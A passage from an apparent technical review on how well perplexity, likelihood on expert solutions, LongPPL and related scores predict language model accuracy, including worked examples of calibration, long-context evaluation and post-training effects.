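The expert's reasoning helped greatly on the three benchmarks with short answers but made little difference on the other three, whose answers are already worked solutions or programs.

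The last column is Koh and colleagues' full method, rBridge, which also gives each token a weight:

weighted loss of a token = −ln p(token) × w

Here p is the small model's probability for the token, and w is the expert's probability for it, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If the expert gave three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, their weights would be 0, 0.8 and 1. The weights are meant to make the essential steps of a solution count more than its formatting and style. Since the two models may have different tokenizers, the method assigns the probability of each expert token to every letter in it, then averages over the letters in each of the small model's tokens. The weights raised the average R² only from 0.867 to 0.874, so nearly all of the improvement came from using the expert's reasoning.

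These R² values come from a single training run, in which both models improve as training goes on, so they don't show that the score can rank different models. Koh and colleagues also tested rBridge on the datasets from DataDecide. Using models with fewer than 100 million parameters, it ranked up to 80.8% of dataset pairs correctly on two benchmarks. The other scores they tried needed at least 100 times as much computation to do as well. In a third test, they fitted curves on one dataset and used them to predict the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on another. The predictions ranked the two datasets correctly on all five benchmarks, compared with four without the weights. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one pair of datasets.

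### Ranking reasoning models on expert solutions

In the experiments on training data, the models shared a design and a tokenizer. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, tried the harder problem of ranking 18 reasoning models from six families. The models had between 0.6 and 70 billion parameters and had gone through six kinds of post-training. They were ranked on six hard benchmarks: two mathematics contests (AIME and HMMT), a programming olympiad (USACO), and three sets of advanced questions (GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA).

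Three strong open-weight models wrote the expert solutions. Patel and colleagues ran each candidate model over the last 1,000 tokens of every solution without generating any text, which took under five minutes per evaluation. They kept solutions that reached a wrong answer, to allow for mistakes by the expert models.

At every token, they recorded ten statistics about the candidate's predictions. These include the loss, the entropy, the rank of the expert's token in the candidate's list, and whether that token was among the candidate's top one, two, three or five. They then averaged each statistic over the solution in eight ways, using

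score = Σ wₜmₜ ÷ Σ wₜ

where mₜ is the statistic at token t and wₜ is its weight. Some weightings emphasize rare tokens, for example, and others emphasize places where the candidate is uncertain. Ten statistics and eight weightings give 80 scores.

Patel and colleagues combined the 80 scores with a linear RankSVM, which learns a coefficient for each score so that the more accurate model gets the higher total in as many pairs of models as possible. They fitted it on four benchmarks with a random 60% of the models, then used it to rank all 18 models on the other two benchmarks. They repeated this for all 15 ways of leaving out two benchmarks and for 20 random selections of models. The last column below converts the Spearman correlations to the share of model pairs ranked correctly, assuming roughly normal distributions.

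| Score | Average Spearman correlation with accuracy | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on web pages | 0.36 | 62% |
| rBridge | 0.33 | 61% |
| Best single score on the other benchmarks | 0.54 | 69% |
| Best combination of three scores | 0.78 | 79% |
| RankSVM on all 80 scores | 0.81 | 81% |

For these models, likelihood on the task's own solutions predicted accuracy no better than likelihood on general text. On MMLU-Pro, the unweighted loss on expert solutions had a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.33 for rBridge and 0.52 for loss on web pages. Patel and colleagues don't mention converting any of these losses to bits per byte, so differences between tokenizers may have weakened all three correlations. But the other statistics come from the same predictions on the same solutions, and some of them predicted accuracy much better.

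### Which statistics help?

The score the procedure chose most often, 32% of the time, was agreement with the expert on rare tokens. This is the share of positions where the candidate's most likely token is the one the expert used, with common tokens given less weight. Patel and colleagues point out that nearly all models can predict punctuation and words like "the". Models differ more on variable names, technical terms and important numbers.

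The weighting may matter less than this suggests. Each token's weight is 1 minus its frequency, so if frequency means the token's share of the text, even a token that makes up 5% of the text gets a weight of 0.95. Agreement without weighting was the second most common choice. The main advantage of agreement may be that it doesn't depend on how confident the candidate is, whereas a few tokens with very low probabilities can dominate the loss. An overconfident model could therefore have a high loss while agreeing with the expert as often as a better calibrated one.

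In the combinations of three, the most common choice was entropy weighted by entropy, or ΣH² ÷ ΣH. This is an average of the candidate's uncertainty that gives more weight to the places where it is most uncertain. For example, entropies of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5 give 0.35, while four entropies of 0.2 give 0.2, although both sets have an ordinary average of 0.2. Patel and colleagues think a good model is uncertain at the critical steps and confident elsewhere. The statistic doesn't depend on which token the expert used next, so the expert's solution matters only as context. They add that their analysis shows where the useful information is, but not why the method works.

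### How far to trust the 0.81

The correlation of 0.81 depends on knowing how accurate some of the models are on similar benchmarks, which the two losses don't require. With only one such benchmark to learn from, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70, depending on how many models had known results.

Anyone with these results could also rank the models by their average accuracy on the four known benchmarks, since a model that does well on one mathematics contest probably does well on another. Patel and colleagues don't report how well this method, or the number of parameters alone, would rank the models. Unlike average accuracy, the learned combination can score a new model with no known results. But 11 of the 18 models in each test were also used to fit the combination, so the 0.81 doesn't measure how well it ranks new models.

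The sample of 18 models is also small. For a single benchmark, the 95% confidence interval is very roughly 0.54 to 0.93 for a Spearman correlation of 0.81, and −0.14 to 0.72 for a correlation of 0.36. Using six benchmarks adds less evidence than it seems to, because the same models are tested on each. Half of the models also belong to the Qwen3 family, as does one of the three experts, and a model may agree with an expert partly because the two had similar training.

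Patel and colleagues used the results from all six benchmarks to search for the best combination of three scores, and found one with a correlation of 0.88. They treat this as an upper bound for any three scores. But there are 82,160 ways to choose three scores from 80, so some of that 0.88 is probably luck.

The method also needs expert solutions. Patel (2026), in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, argues that a handful of these will always be easier to get than everything needed to run the real test. This is plausible for tasks that need human graders or laboratory experiments. The advantage is smaller on a mathematics contest, where a correct expert solution already contains the answer, so one could have the candidate models solve the problems and check their answers against it. The paper tests the ranking method only on benchmarks that are fairly easy to grade, and leaves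 out open-ended writing and tasks in which models act as agents.

The expert can be a person or a closed commercial model, because the method uses only the text of the expert's solution. The candidates have to provide probabilities for text they didn't write, so in practice they have to be open-weight models.

### Choosing data and forecasting a training run

Patel and colleagues also tried their scores on the 25 datasets from DataDecide, using solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B. The best score ranked more than 85% of pairs of datasets correctly with about 0.001% of the computation needed for the large models. It beat rBridge at almost every compute budget. Measuring accuracy directly took about 10,000 times as much computation to match it. The researchers seem to have picked this score after seeing how all 80 scores did, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new datasets.

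The winning score was top-five agreement weighted toward common tokens. But in the best combination of three scores for ranking reasoning models, it had a negative coefficient. A plausible reason is that a 4-million-parameter model is still learning to predict common words, while any competent reasoning model can already do so. So a score chosen for one kind of comparison may be useless or even misleading for another.

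The last experiments followed one model, OLMo-3-7B, during pretraining. Patel and colleagues fitted curves relating accuracy to three predictors over the first 80,000 training steps, then used the curves to predict accuracy at 1.4 million steps. Across ten benchmarks, the average error was 2.4 percentage points for the token scores, 5.9 for loss on web pages and 5.5 for the amount of training. However, the token scores had the smallest error on only five of the ten.

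The predictions from token scores and from loss seem to use values measured at the final checkpoint, which a real forecast would also have to predict. In a separate test on the six reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated the token scores from 350,000 steps to 1.3 million, with an average error of 3% of each score's range. They didn't then use the extrapolated scores to predict accuracy, and the combined error of the two steps could be larger than the error of either one alone.

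## How can a more accurate model have worse perplexity?

Perplexity depends on how confident a model is as well as how often it is right, so the less accurate of two models can have the lower perplexity, even when measured on the correct answers. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, using a case simple enough to solve exactly.

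### The price of a confident mistake

Suppose a model chooses between two answers to each question and always gives its choice the same probability, 1 − γ. The other answer gets γ. If the model's accuracy is a, the correct answer has a probability of 1 − γ on a share a of the questions and γ on the rest. The log-perplexity of the correct answers (the logarithm of perplexity, which is the same as the loss) is then

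log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

Here are two models of this kind:

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss from right answers | Loss from wrong answers | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 80% | 0.70 | 0.285 | 0.241 | 0.526 |
| Model R | 85% | 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.691 | 0.699 |

Model R is more accurate, but model P has the lower perplexity. Each of R's right answers adds 0.01 to its total loss and each wrong one adds 4.61, so the 15% of answers that are wrong account for 99% of the loss. R's average loss is even slightly higher than that of a model that always gives each answer 50% (ln 2, or 0.693).

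A more accurate model can have worse perplexity because the logarithm changes much faster near 0 than near 1. Raising confidence from 0.70 to 0.99 lowers the log loss by 0.35 nats on each right answer and raises it by 3.40 on each wrong one. A model that became this much more confident without changing any answers would improve its perplexity only if its accuracy was above 91%.

We can also calculate how accurate R would have to be to match P. Call P's log-perplexity L, and write a′ and γ′ for the new model's values. Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives

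L = −a′ ln(1 − γ′) − (1 − a′) ln γ′

and solving for a′ gives the critical accuracy:

a′ = (L + ln γ′) ÷ (ln γ′ − ln(1 − γ′))

For R this is (0.526 − 4.605) ÷ (−4.605 + 0.010), or 88.8%. The same formula gives the accuracy that a model needs to match P at other levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Accuracy needed to match P |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 80.0% |
| 0.80 | 78.1% |
| 0.90 | 80.8% |
| 0.95 | 83.9% |
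| 0.99 | 88.8% |
| 0.999 | 92.4% |

A perfectly confident model would have to be perfectly accurate to match P's perplexity. But because P is underconfident, a model with a confidence of 0.80 can match it with lower accuracy. Veličković and colleagues point out that this effect can be large. For example, if an 80% accurate model has a confidence of 0.60, a model with a confidence of 0.75 has lower perplexity at any accuracy above 72.3%.

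If R's confidence had matched its accuracy of 85%, its log-perplexity would have been 0.423, and it would have had the better perplexity by a wide margin. But when confidence varies between questions, good calibration doesn't guarantee that the more accurate model will have better perplexity. Suppose one model is 80% confident on every question and right on 80% of them. Another is certain and right on half the questions, and assigns 50% to each of the two answers on the other half. Both are calibrated, but the second has an accuracy of 75% and a log-perplexity of 0.347, compared with 80% and 0.500 for the first. The second model has better perplexity because its confidence distinguishes the questions it can answer from those it can't, which accuracy doesn't measure.

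Overconfidence instead raises own-response likelihood, the likelihood a model assigns to the answers it chooses, so this measure would favor R. R's answers have an average log-likelihood of −0.01, compared with −0.36 for P's.

### One wrong bit in a long copy

With long texts, averaging can hide a mistake. Veličković and colleagues prove this for the task of copying a string of bits. The model reads a string such as 01010, followed by a stop symbol, and has to write 01010. The proof makes these assumptions:

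- The model is a decoder-only transformer, the usual design for language models, in which each token can draw only on earlier ones.
- Its position encodings are compact, which means that the numbers telling the network where each token stands stay within fixed limits however long the text is. The rotary encodings in most current models meet this condition.
- It uses greedy decoding.
- No probability falls below some tiny positive floor, so no single token has an infinite loss.
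- There is an infinite bitstring whose first N bits the model copies correctly for every N, and the probability of each correct bit exceeds 1/2 by at least some fixed margin.

So for every large enough N, the model wrongly copies some other string of N bits, even though that string has almost the same log-perplexity as the first. If the model copies the first string with certainty, the log-perplexity of the wrongly copied strings approaches zero as N grows.

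The proof relies on a theorem from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. They showed that if two prompts have the same length and the same last token, and differ in a small enough share of their tokens, such a transformer makes almost the same prediction for both. Since the theorem limits the share of tokens that differ, a single changed token is always below the limit once the text is long enough. The rest of the argument goes like this:

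1. Take the first N bits of the string that the model copies correctly, and change one of them.
2. If N is large, the model's predictions hardly change. The original bit had a probability comfortably above 1/2 at every step, so it still has more than 1/2.
3. Greedy decoding therefore writes out the original string, which is wrong at the changed bit.
4. The other N − 1 bits are the same in both strings and have nearly the same probabilities as before. The changed bit is improbable, but the floor limits its loss, and dividing by N makes its effect on the average as small as we like.

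Suppose the model gives every bit of the original string a probability of 0.999, so that the changed bit has a probability of 0.001. These are the log-perplexities:

| Length in bits | Original string, copied correctly | Altered string, copied wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.692 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.070 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The theorem compares two strings under one model, but the same effect could make perplexity rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a second model gives every bit of the altered 1,000-bit string a probability of 0.99. With greedy decoding it copies the string perfectly, but its log-perplexity is 0.010, worse than the first model's 0.008.

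This example depends on greedy decoding. If the second model sampled its output, it would almost never copy all 1,000 bits correctly. Even a probability of 0.999 per bit gives only a 37% chance of a perfect copy. Veličković and colleagues extend their argument to sampling and find that, if the string is long enough, a model confident enough to copy the original reliably will probably also output the original when given the altered string.

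We can't tell from the theorem how common such strings are or how long they have to be. To see whether the effect appears in practice, Veličković and colleagues compared a string of zeros with the same string ending in a 1. They tested Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 4B and a small transformer they had trained to copy up to 16 bits. In both models, the predictions for the two strings became more alike as the strings got longer. The probability of copying the final 1 fell sharply, while the two log-perplexities moved closer together.

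The results for Gemma show a trend, but the points are scattered. The model sometimes predicted a new line or the end of its turn too early, which added noise to both the probabilities and the perplexities. Veličković and colleagues attribute these early predictions partly to the model's inability to count the zeros.

In a related test, Pasten and colleagues gave several language models a prompt of 190 zeros, then 100 versions of it with a single symbol changed at random. None of the changes affected any model's next token. The models were most sensitive to changes near the end of the string, so the 1 at the end of Veličković and colleagues' strings should have been relatively easy to detect.

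### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

How often perplexity misranks models depends on how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and that match can change on unfamiliar inputs. Veličković and colleagues tested this on parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. The rule is simple, but transformers have trouble applying it to strings longer than those they trained on.

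Researchers trained a transformer on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. They tested every checkpoint on new strings of familiar lengths and on strings of 128 bits. On the familiar lengths, the Pearson correlation between log-perplexity and the task score was −0.94, so lower perplexity went with better scores. On the long strings it was +0.31, so checkpoints with worse perplexity had a weak tendency to score better. The checkpoint that scored best on the long strings had one of the worst perplexities and was one of the most confident.

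With about 50 checkpoints, a correlation of 0.31 is only just distinguishable from zero, and checkpoints from one training run aren't independent. It's safer to conclude that perplexity stopped being useful on the long strings than that it reliably ranked the checkpoints in reverse. The experiment also used only one small model on an artificial task. But a validation set that resembles the training data would not have revealed the problem, and people often want a substitute for accuracy because a task is new.

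### Words that depend on distant text

Averaging also makes perplexity misleading on ordinary long documents. Developers often extend a model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, and use low perplexity on long documents as evidence that the extension worked. But most words are predictable from the text just before them. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) reports that Llama 2, whose window is only 4,096 tokens, had about the same perplexity as models built for much longer texts.

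*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) shows that perplexity can be misleading on long texts. The researchers tested, without any further training, YaRN, a method that rescales a model's position encodings so that it can accept longer texts. On texts up to twice the original length, perplexity stayed flat, but the model couldn't find a fact placed far back in the text. Cutting off the distant text gave almost the same results on both measures.

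Average loss can hide a model's weakness at using distant text when few tokens depend on it. Suppose 2% of the tokens in a document do. One model has a loss of 1.00 on these tokens and 1.50 on the others, and a second model has losses of 2.00 and 1.47. The second is far worse at using distant text, but its average loss is 1.48, compared with 1.49 for the first.

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?*, separated the two kinds of token in LongEval, a test in which a model has to find a number in a long list. In an answer such as "The <REGISTER_CONTENT> in line tender-clause is <45129>", only the number requires the list. The rest follows from the question. These are some of their results for one model, CLEX-7B:

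| Prompt length in tokens | Accuracy | Perplexity on the number | Perplexity on the other words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 34% | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| 4,000 | 84% | 1.23 | 2.17 |
| 15,000 | 50% | 1.63 | 2.14 |
| 28,000 | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Perplexity on the number even picked up the model's odd failure at 3,000 tokens. Perplexity on the other words barely changed.

Ordinary documents don't come with the important tokens marked, so Fang and colleagues use a separate model, the evaluator, to find them. The evaluator predicts each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only about the last 4,096 tokens. A token counts as a key token if it meets two conditions:

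- ln p(token | full text) − ln p(token | recent text) > 2, so the full text makes the token at least 7.4 times as probable.
- ln p(token | full text) > −2, so the token has a probability above 0.135 once the evaluator has the full text.

Suppose a story introduces a dog named Buddy and mentions him again much later. If the later name has a probability of 0.8 with the full text and 0.1 without it, the difference in log-probability is ln 8, or about 2.08, so the name is a key token. The new measure, LongPPL, is the tested model's perplexity on the key tokens alone.

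Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 long government reports and compared it with the models' scores on three long-document benchmarks. The table shows Pearson correlations, so values near −1 are best. Ordinary perplexity has ranges because the paper gives slightly different figures in different places.

| Benchmark | Ordinary perplexity | LongPPL, 72B evaluator | LongPPL, 8B evaluator |
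|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench | −0.18 to −0.11 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| LongEval | 0.24 to 0.31 | −0.86 | −0.89 |
| RULER | 0.27 to 0.33 | −0.84 | −0.90 |

With only nine models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.84 runs from about −0.97 to −0.40. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to ordinary perplexity, because the models have different tokenizers. The five lowest perplexities all belong to models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, which have small vocabularies. But tokenizers can't fully explain why the two measures differ, because FILM-7B has the worst ordinary perplexity of those five and the second-best LongPPL of all nine models.

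LongPPL works without labels but needs a good evaluator model to choose the key tokens. When Fang and colleagues let each model choose its own, nearly all the models got the same score. Using an 8B evaluator raised the time per document from 2.8 to 11.3 seconds for a 7B model, although the key tokens can be saved and reused.

The measure also has a narrow purpose. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that it became unstable on documents with fewer than 10 key tokens. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compares ways of writing out reasoning. Two versions of LongPPL had Spearman correlations with performance of 0.60 and 0.62, compared with 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The reasoning was short, so there was little distant text to use.

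### Does ordinary perplexity really miss long-range ability?

Distant text affects ordinary perplexity a little. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) found that doubling the context usually made more than 40% of tokens easier to predict and a smaller share harder. Most of these improvements could be small, so the result is compatible with Fang and colleagues' finding that fewer than 10% of tokens depend heavily on distant text.

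*A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2024) argues that perplexity had looked uninformative because earlier studies compared models with different origins and training data. The researchers applied ten methods of extending the context window to the same Llama 2 model, using the same data for every method that needed training. They found that models with lower perplexity generally did better on long documents.

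Their results support this for large differences in perplexity but not for small ones. Across all ten methods, the Spearman correlation between low perplexity and a high RULER score is about 0.85. Among the five methods with the lowest perplexities, it is close to zero. Two of these, position interpolation and YaRN, had the same perplexity of 5.85, but their RULER scores were 57.7 and 37.0.

In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same data with the same tokenizer, then extended their context windows with the same recipe. The models differed in four design choices, including whether some layers could use only the most recent 4,096 tokens. Scores on HELMET, a set of long-document tasks, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

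Loss at the end of pretraining explained only 29% of the variation in these scores, and loss at the end of the extension explained 6%. Reference likelihood on 16 short benchmarks explained 17%. A count of how many of the four design choices each model used explained 67%. LongPPL, by contrast, closely tracked both HELMET and RULER.

This is an important exception to the idea that models trained on the same data have the same abilities when they reach the same perplexity. The four choices hardly affected how well the models predicted ordinary text, but together they badly limited the models' ability to use distant text.

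Developers have started to use LongPPL to monitor training. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) fitted a formula to the logarithm of LongPPL in small models and predicted the values for larger ones with an average error below 2%. RULER scores also kept improving with further long-document training, though this result comes from a single training recipe.

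### The right order for the wrong reason

Even when perplexity ranks two texts correctly, the difference may come from words other than those expected to matter. Prins, Punzo and colleagues tested this in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026), using pairs of sentences that differ in one or a few words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They put each pair into a correct and an incorrect prompt and counted a model as right if it gave the correct prompt the lower perplexity. They then measured how much of the difference in perplexity came from the words that distinguish the sentences, which they call pivotal tokens.

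The tests covered four base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Pivotal tokens contributed more than other tokens, but on average they never accounted for the whole difference. On two grammar tasks, one about pronouns and one about whether a noun refers to something living, they accounted for at most half. Some of the rest came from the period at the end of the sentence. Models could also be highly accurate without showing the expected pattern, and accuracy wasn't correlated with the share of the difference that came from pivotal tokens.

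The reverse happened in a control task with lists of nonsense words, in which one list contained a single real word. The real word accounted for most of the difference in perplexity, as it should, but accuracy still depended heavily on which list came first.

These results don't necessarily mean that the models used bad shortcuts, because changing one word can reasonably change the probability of later ones. In a sentence about how "the rich" or "the poor" handle money, for instance, the first noun affects how likely the rest is. Prins and colleagues acknowledge that a model may need to judge such sentences as a whole. But if much of the difference comes from punctuation or prompt order, a correct ranking on one set of sentences is weaker evidence that perplexity will give a correct ranking on another.

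### Is the logarithm or the averaging at fault?

Fang and colleagues consider whether perplexity fails on long documents because log-likelihood itself is a flawed measure or because the average includes too many irrelevant tokens. They favor the second explanation, since perplexity worked well once they computed it on only the relevant tokens.

Veličković and colleagues agree that averaging is a problem. Their copying theorem depends almost entirely on it, and they note that LongPPL might avoid the effect because it averages over far fewer tokens. But they argue that the logarithm is a problem too. Models P and R each give a single answer per question, so there are no irrelevant tokens to average over, and perplexity still favors the less accurate model.

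An experiment by Fang and colleagues suggests that both explanations are partly right. They dropped the second condition for key tokens, which had excluded tokens that were improbable even with the full text. The average still included only tokens that the distant text made much more probable, but its correlations with the three benchmarks weakened to −0.34, −0.03 and 0.11. The newly included tokens have large losses, so a few of them can dominate the average, much as R's confident mistakes dominate its score.

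The two problems also need different remedies. Scoring only the relevant tokens reduces the dilution, but a model that is confidently wrong on a few of them will still score poorly. Counting how often the model's most likely token is correct, as in the agreement scores that Patel and colleagues used on expert solutions, removes the extra penalty for confidence. On a long document, though, this count would mostly measure how well the model predicts easy words unless it was also limited to relevant tokens.

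## Does the link survive post-training and compression?

Most of the evidence that perplexity predicts performance comes from base models. Post-training can make a model worse at predicting web pages while improving its answers, which is probably why perplexity ranked instruction-tuned models less accurately in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Post-training also concentrates a model's probability on fewer responses and can change its calibration, which affects the likelihood it assigns to its own responses. Compression, which reduces the memory or computation a finished model needs, causes a different problem because it can damage some abilities much more than others.

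### Why rewarding correct answers leads to overconfidence

Suppose a model is given many similar questions with two possible answers, and the first answer is right 70% of the time. If the model gives the first answer probability p, the expected log-likelihood of the correct answer is 0.7 ln p + 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is highest when p is 0.7, so pretraining favors a probability that matches the true frequency.

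Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Software checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If a question has two possible answers, with 70% and 30% chances of being right, and the model gives the likelier one with probability p, its expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), or 0.3 + 0.4p. This is highest when p is 1.

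| | p = 0.7 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when sampling | 58% | 70% |
| Mean confidence in the answer given | 58% | 100% |
| Average log-likelihood of the answer given | −0.61 | 0 |

The reward makes the model both more accurate and badly overconfident. How much more confident a model becomes depends on how its developer trained it, so ranking models by confidence may give the wrong order.

### Calibration before and after post-training

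The early evidence came mostly from multiple-choice questions, where one token can be the whole answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2020 to 2024, including a 2023 OpenAI report, as strong evidence that base models' next-token probabilities are usually calibrated. Researchers had also suggested that post-training affects calibration, but it was unclear why.

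Nakkiran and colleagues tested this with free-form answers in more than 650 experiments. They used models from several families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. For each question they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence.

Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even those with a billion parameters or fewer, but many instruction-tuned models were overconfident. A comparison of three models from one family suggests that the post-training method matters. A version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on example responses was better calibrated than one that had also gone through direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two responses.

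The paper's explanation is that training with cross-entropy, which preference optimization doesn't use, removes calibration errors that are easy to fix. If a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%, it could reduce its loss by lowering the probability of its top answers to those questions. To learn this correction, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. That's plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much harder for a mathematics problem that takes a page of reasoning.

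Reasoning worsened calibration on mathematics, even in base models. These became underconfident because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on harder problems, so the direction of the error can depend on the task as well as the model.

These confidences come from counting answers, so the experiments don't directly test the likelihood of a single response. For reasoning models, confidence and likelihood can move in opposite directions.

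### Reasoning models can become more or less confident

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, measured the likelihood that Qwen2.5-Math-7B assigned to its own responses before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Before training, right responses generally had a higher average log-likelihood than wrong ones. After training, both averages were higher but the gap between them was smaller, so log-likelihood was less informative about whether a response was right.

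The size of the effect depended on a single training setting. Penalizing entropy made the overconfidence worse, and rewarding entropy reduced it. In another run, Jin and colleagues kept entropy close to its level before training, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was higher than when they let entropy collapse. Comparing the two models by the likelihood each assigned to its own responses would probably have favored the less accurate one.

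They also compared entropy with accuracy during training. The Spearman correlation was −0.89 on LiveCodeBench and +0.63 on IF-Eval, a test of following instructions. On five mathematics benchmarks it was between −0.15 and +0.42. A model with low entropy assigns high likelihood to its own responses, so more confident models were better at programming and worse at following instructions.

Other reasoning models became less confident from token to token as they improved. *The Invisible Leash* reports two kinds of entropy before and after reinforcement learning. Answer entropy measures how much the final answers vary between samples, and token entropy measures the average uncertainty at each step of writing. These are the results *The Invisible Leash* (2025) gives for two models:

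| Model | | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | Before | 54.5% | 1.30 | 0.44 |
| | After | 65.4% | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| DAPO-32B | Before | 43.0% | 1.61 | 0.18 |
| | After | 61.3% | 0.61 | 0.29 |

After training, both models produced fewer distinct final answers but varied more in how they reached them. With sampling at temperature 1, the average log-likelihood of a response depends on token entropy, so it would have ranked each trained model below the much less accurate one it came from. In three other models, the entropy of both tokens and final answers fell. Agreement between sampled answers looks like the safer measure here, though it is also high when a model keeps making the same mistake.

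Post-training also changes the likelihood that models assign to reference solutions. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that during reinforcement learning, models assigned progressively lower likelihood to the solutions they had originally written, right or wrong. A reasoning model may therefore assign low likelihood to a correct solution because it now solves problems in a different style. This might help explain the low correlation between loss on expert solutions and accuracy in Patel and colleagues' tests of reasoning models.

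Developers can train for calibration directly. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence with its answer and adds a Brier score penalty to the reward. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states confidence c, the expected penalty is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c², which is lowest when c equals q. Training with this reward improved calibration with little effect on accuracy, while ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) instead reserves two tokens and trains their relative probability to serve as the confidence. Both methods produce a separate confidence score, so they don't recalibrate the likelihood of the response itself.

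### Choosing a base model to fine-tune

A developer may also want to know, before post-training, which base model will be best afterwards. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested whether perplexity can predict this. They took a 1-billion-parameter model and continued its pretraining in 50 ways, changing the mixture of text, how they filtered or labeled it, and the training objective. They then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task. For each score they tested, they checked how often the model with the better score was also the better one after fine-tuning, across all 1,225 pairs.

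| Score before fine-tuning | Common sense | Questions with retrieved documents | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Accuracy with five examples, retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |

Guessing would get 50%, so a developer would have done better by choosing the model with the *worse* perplexity.

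The choice of models probably explains much of this. Some variants were trained to fill in hidden spans of text, either instead of predicting the next token or as well as doing so. This training puts them at a disadvantage on ordinary perplexity, but earlier research had found that it helps with fine-tuning. The second score in the table measures perplexity on hidden spans, which favors those models. Most developers train their models to predict the next token, so they shouldn't expect perplexity to rank their models in reverse.

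Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine five scores. On models it hadn't seen, it picked the better model in 73% to 75% of pairs, compared with 31% to 37% for ordinary perplexity. A classifier trained on one kind of task worked nearly as well on the other two. Its errors were mostly on pairs with similar results, and it needs a set of already fine-tuned models.

When the pretraining data and objective stay the same, pretraining loss can predict results after reinforcement learning very well. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on chess, which takes little compute. They pretrained models on human games, fine-tuned them on artificial reasoning traces, and then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. The Spearman correlation between pretraining loss and puzzle accuracy at a given amount of reinforcement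 learning was between −0.93 and −0.99, and it got stronger with more reinforcement learning. They found a similar pattern across 14 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model trained mostly on mathematical text.

The correlations use accuracies read from fitted lines, which smooths out some noise, and the models vary widely in size and training length. Even so, reinforcement learning clearly kept models that had started from the same kind of data in roughly the same order.

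Fine-tuning between pretraining and reinforcement learning can disrupt the link. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that repeating the same worked solutions many times raised accuracy at first but reduced the later gains from reinforcement learning. In one case, a model trained on eight passes through the data started reinforcement learning with higher accuracy than one trained on two passes, but finished with lower accuracy. Loss on new solutions revealed the problem by rising sharply as the model overfitted.

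They also tried pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 sampled responses is correct. A model that gets a problem right one time in 20 has a pass@64 of 96% on that problem. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each measure and accuracy after reinforcement learning, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Measure before reinforcement learning | Llama 3 8B, same data | Mistral NeMo 12B, same data | Llama 3 8B, different data | Mistral NeMo 12B, different data |
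|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Loss on new solutions | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

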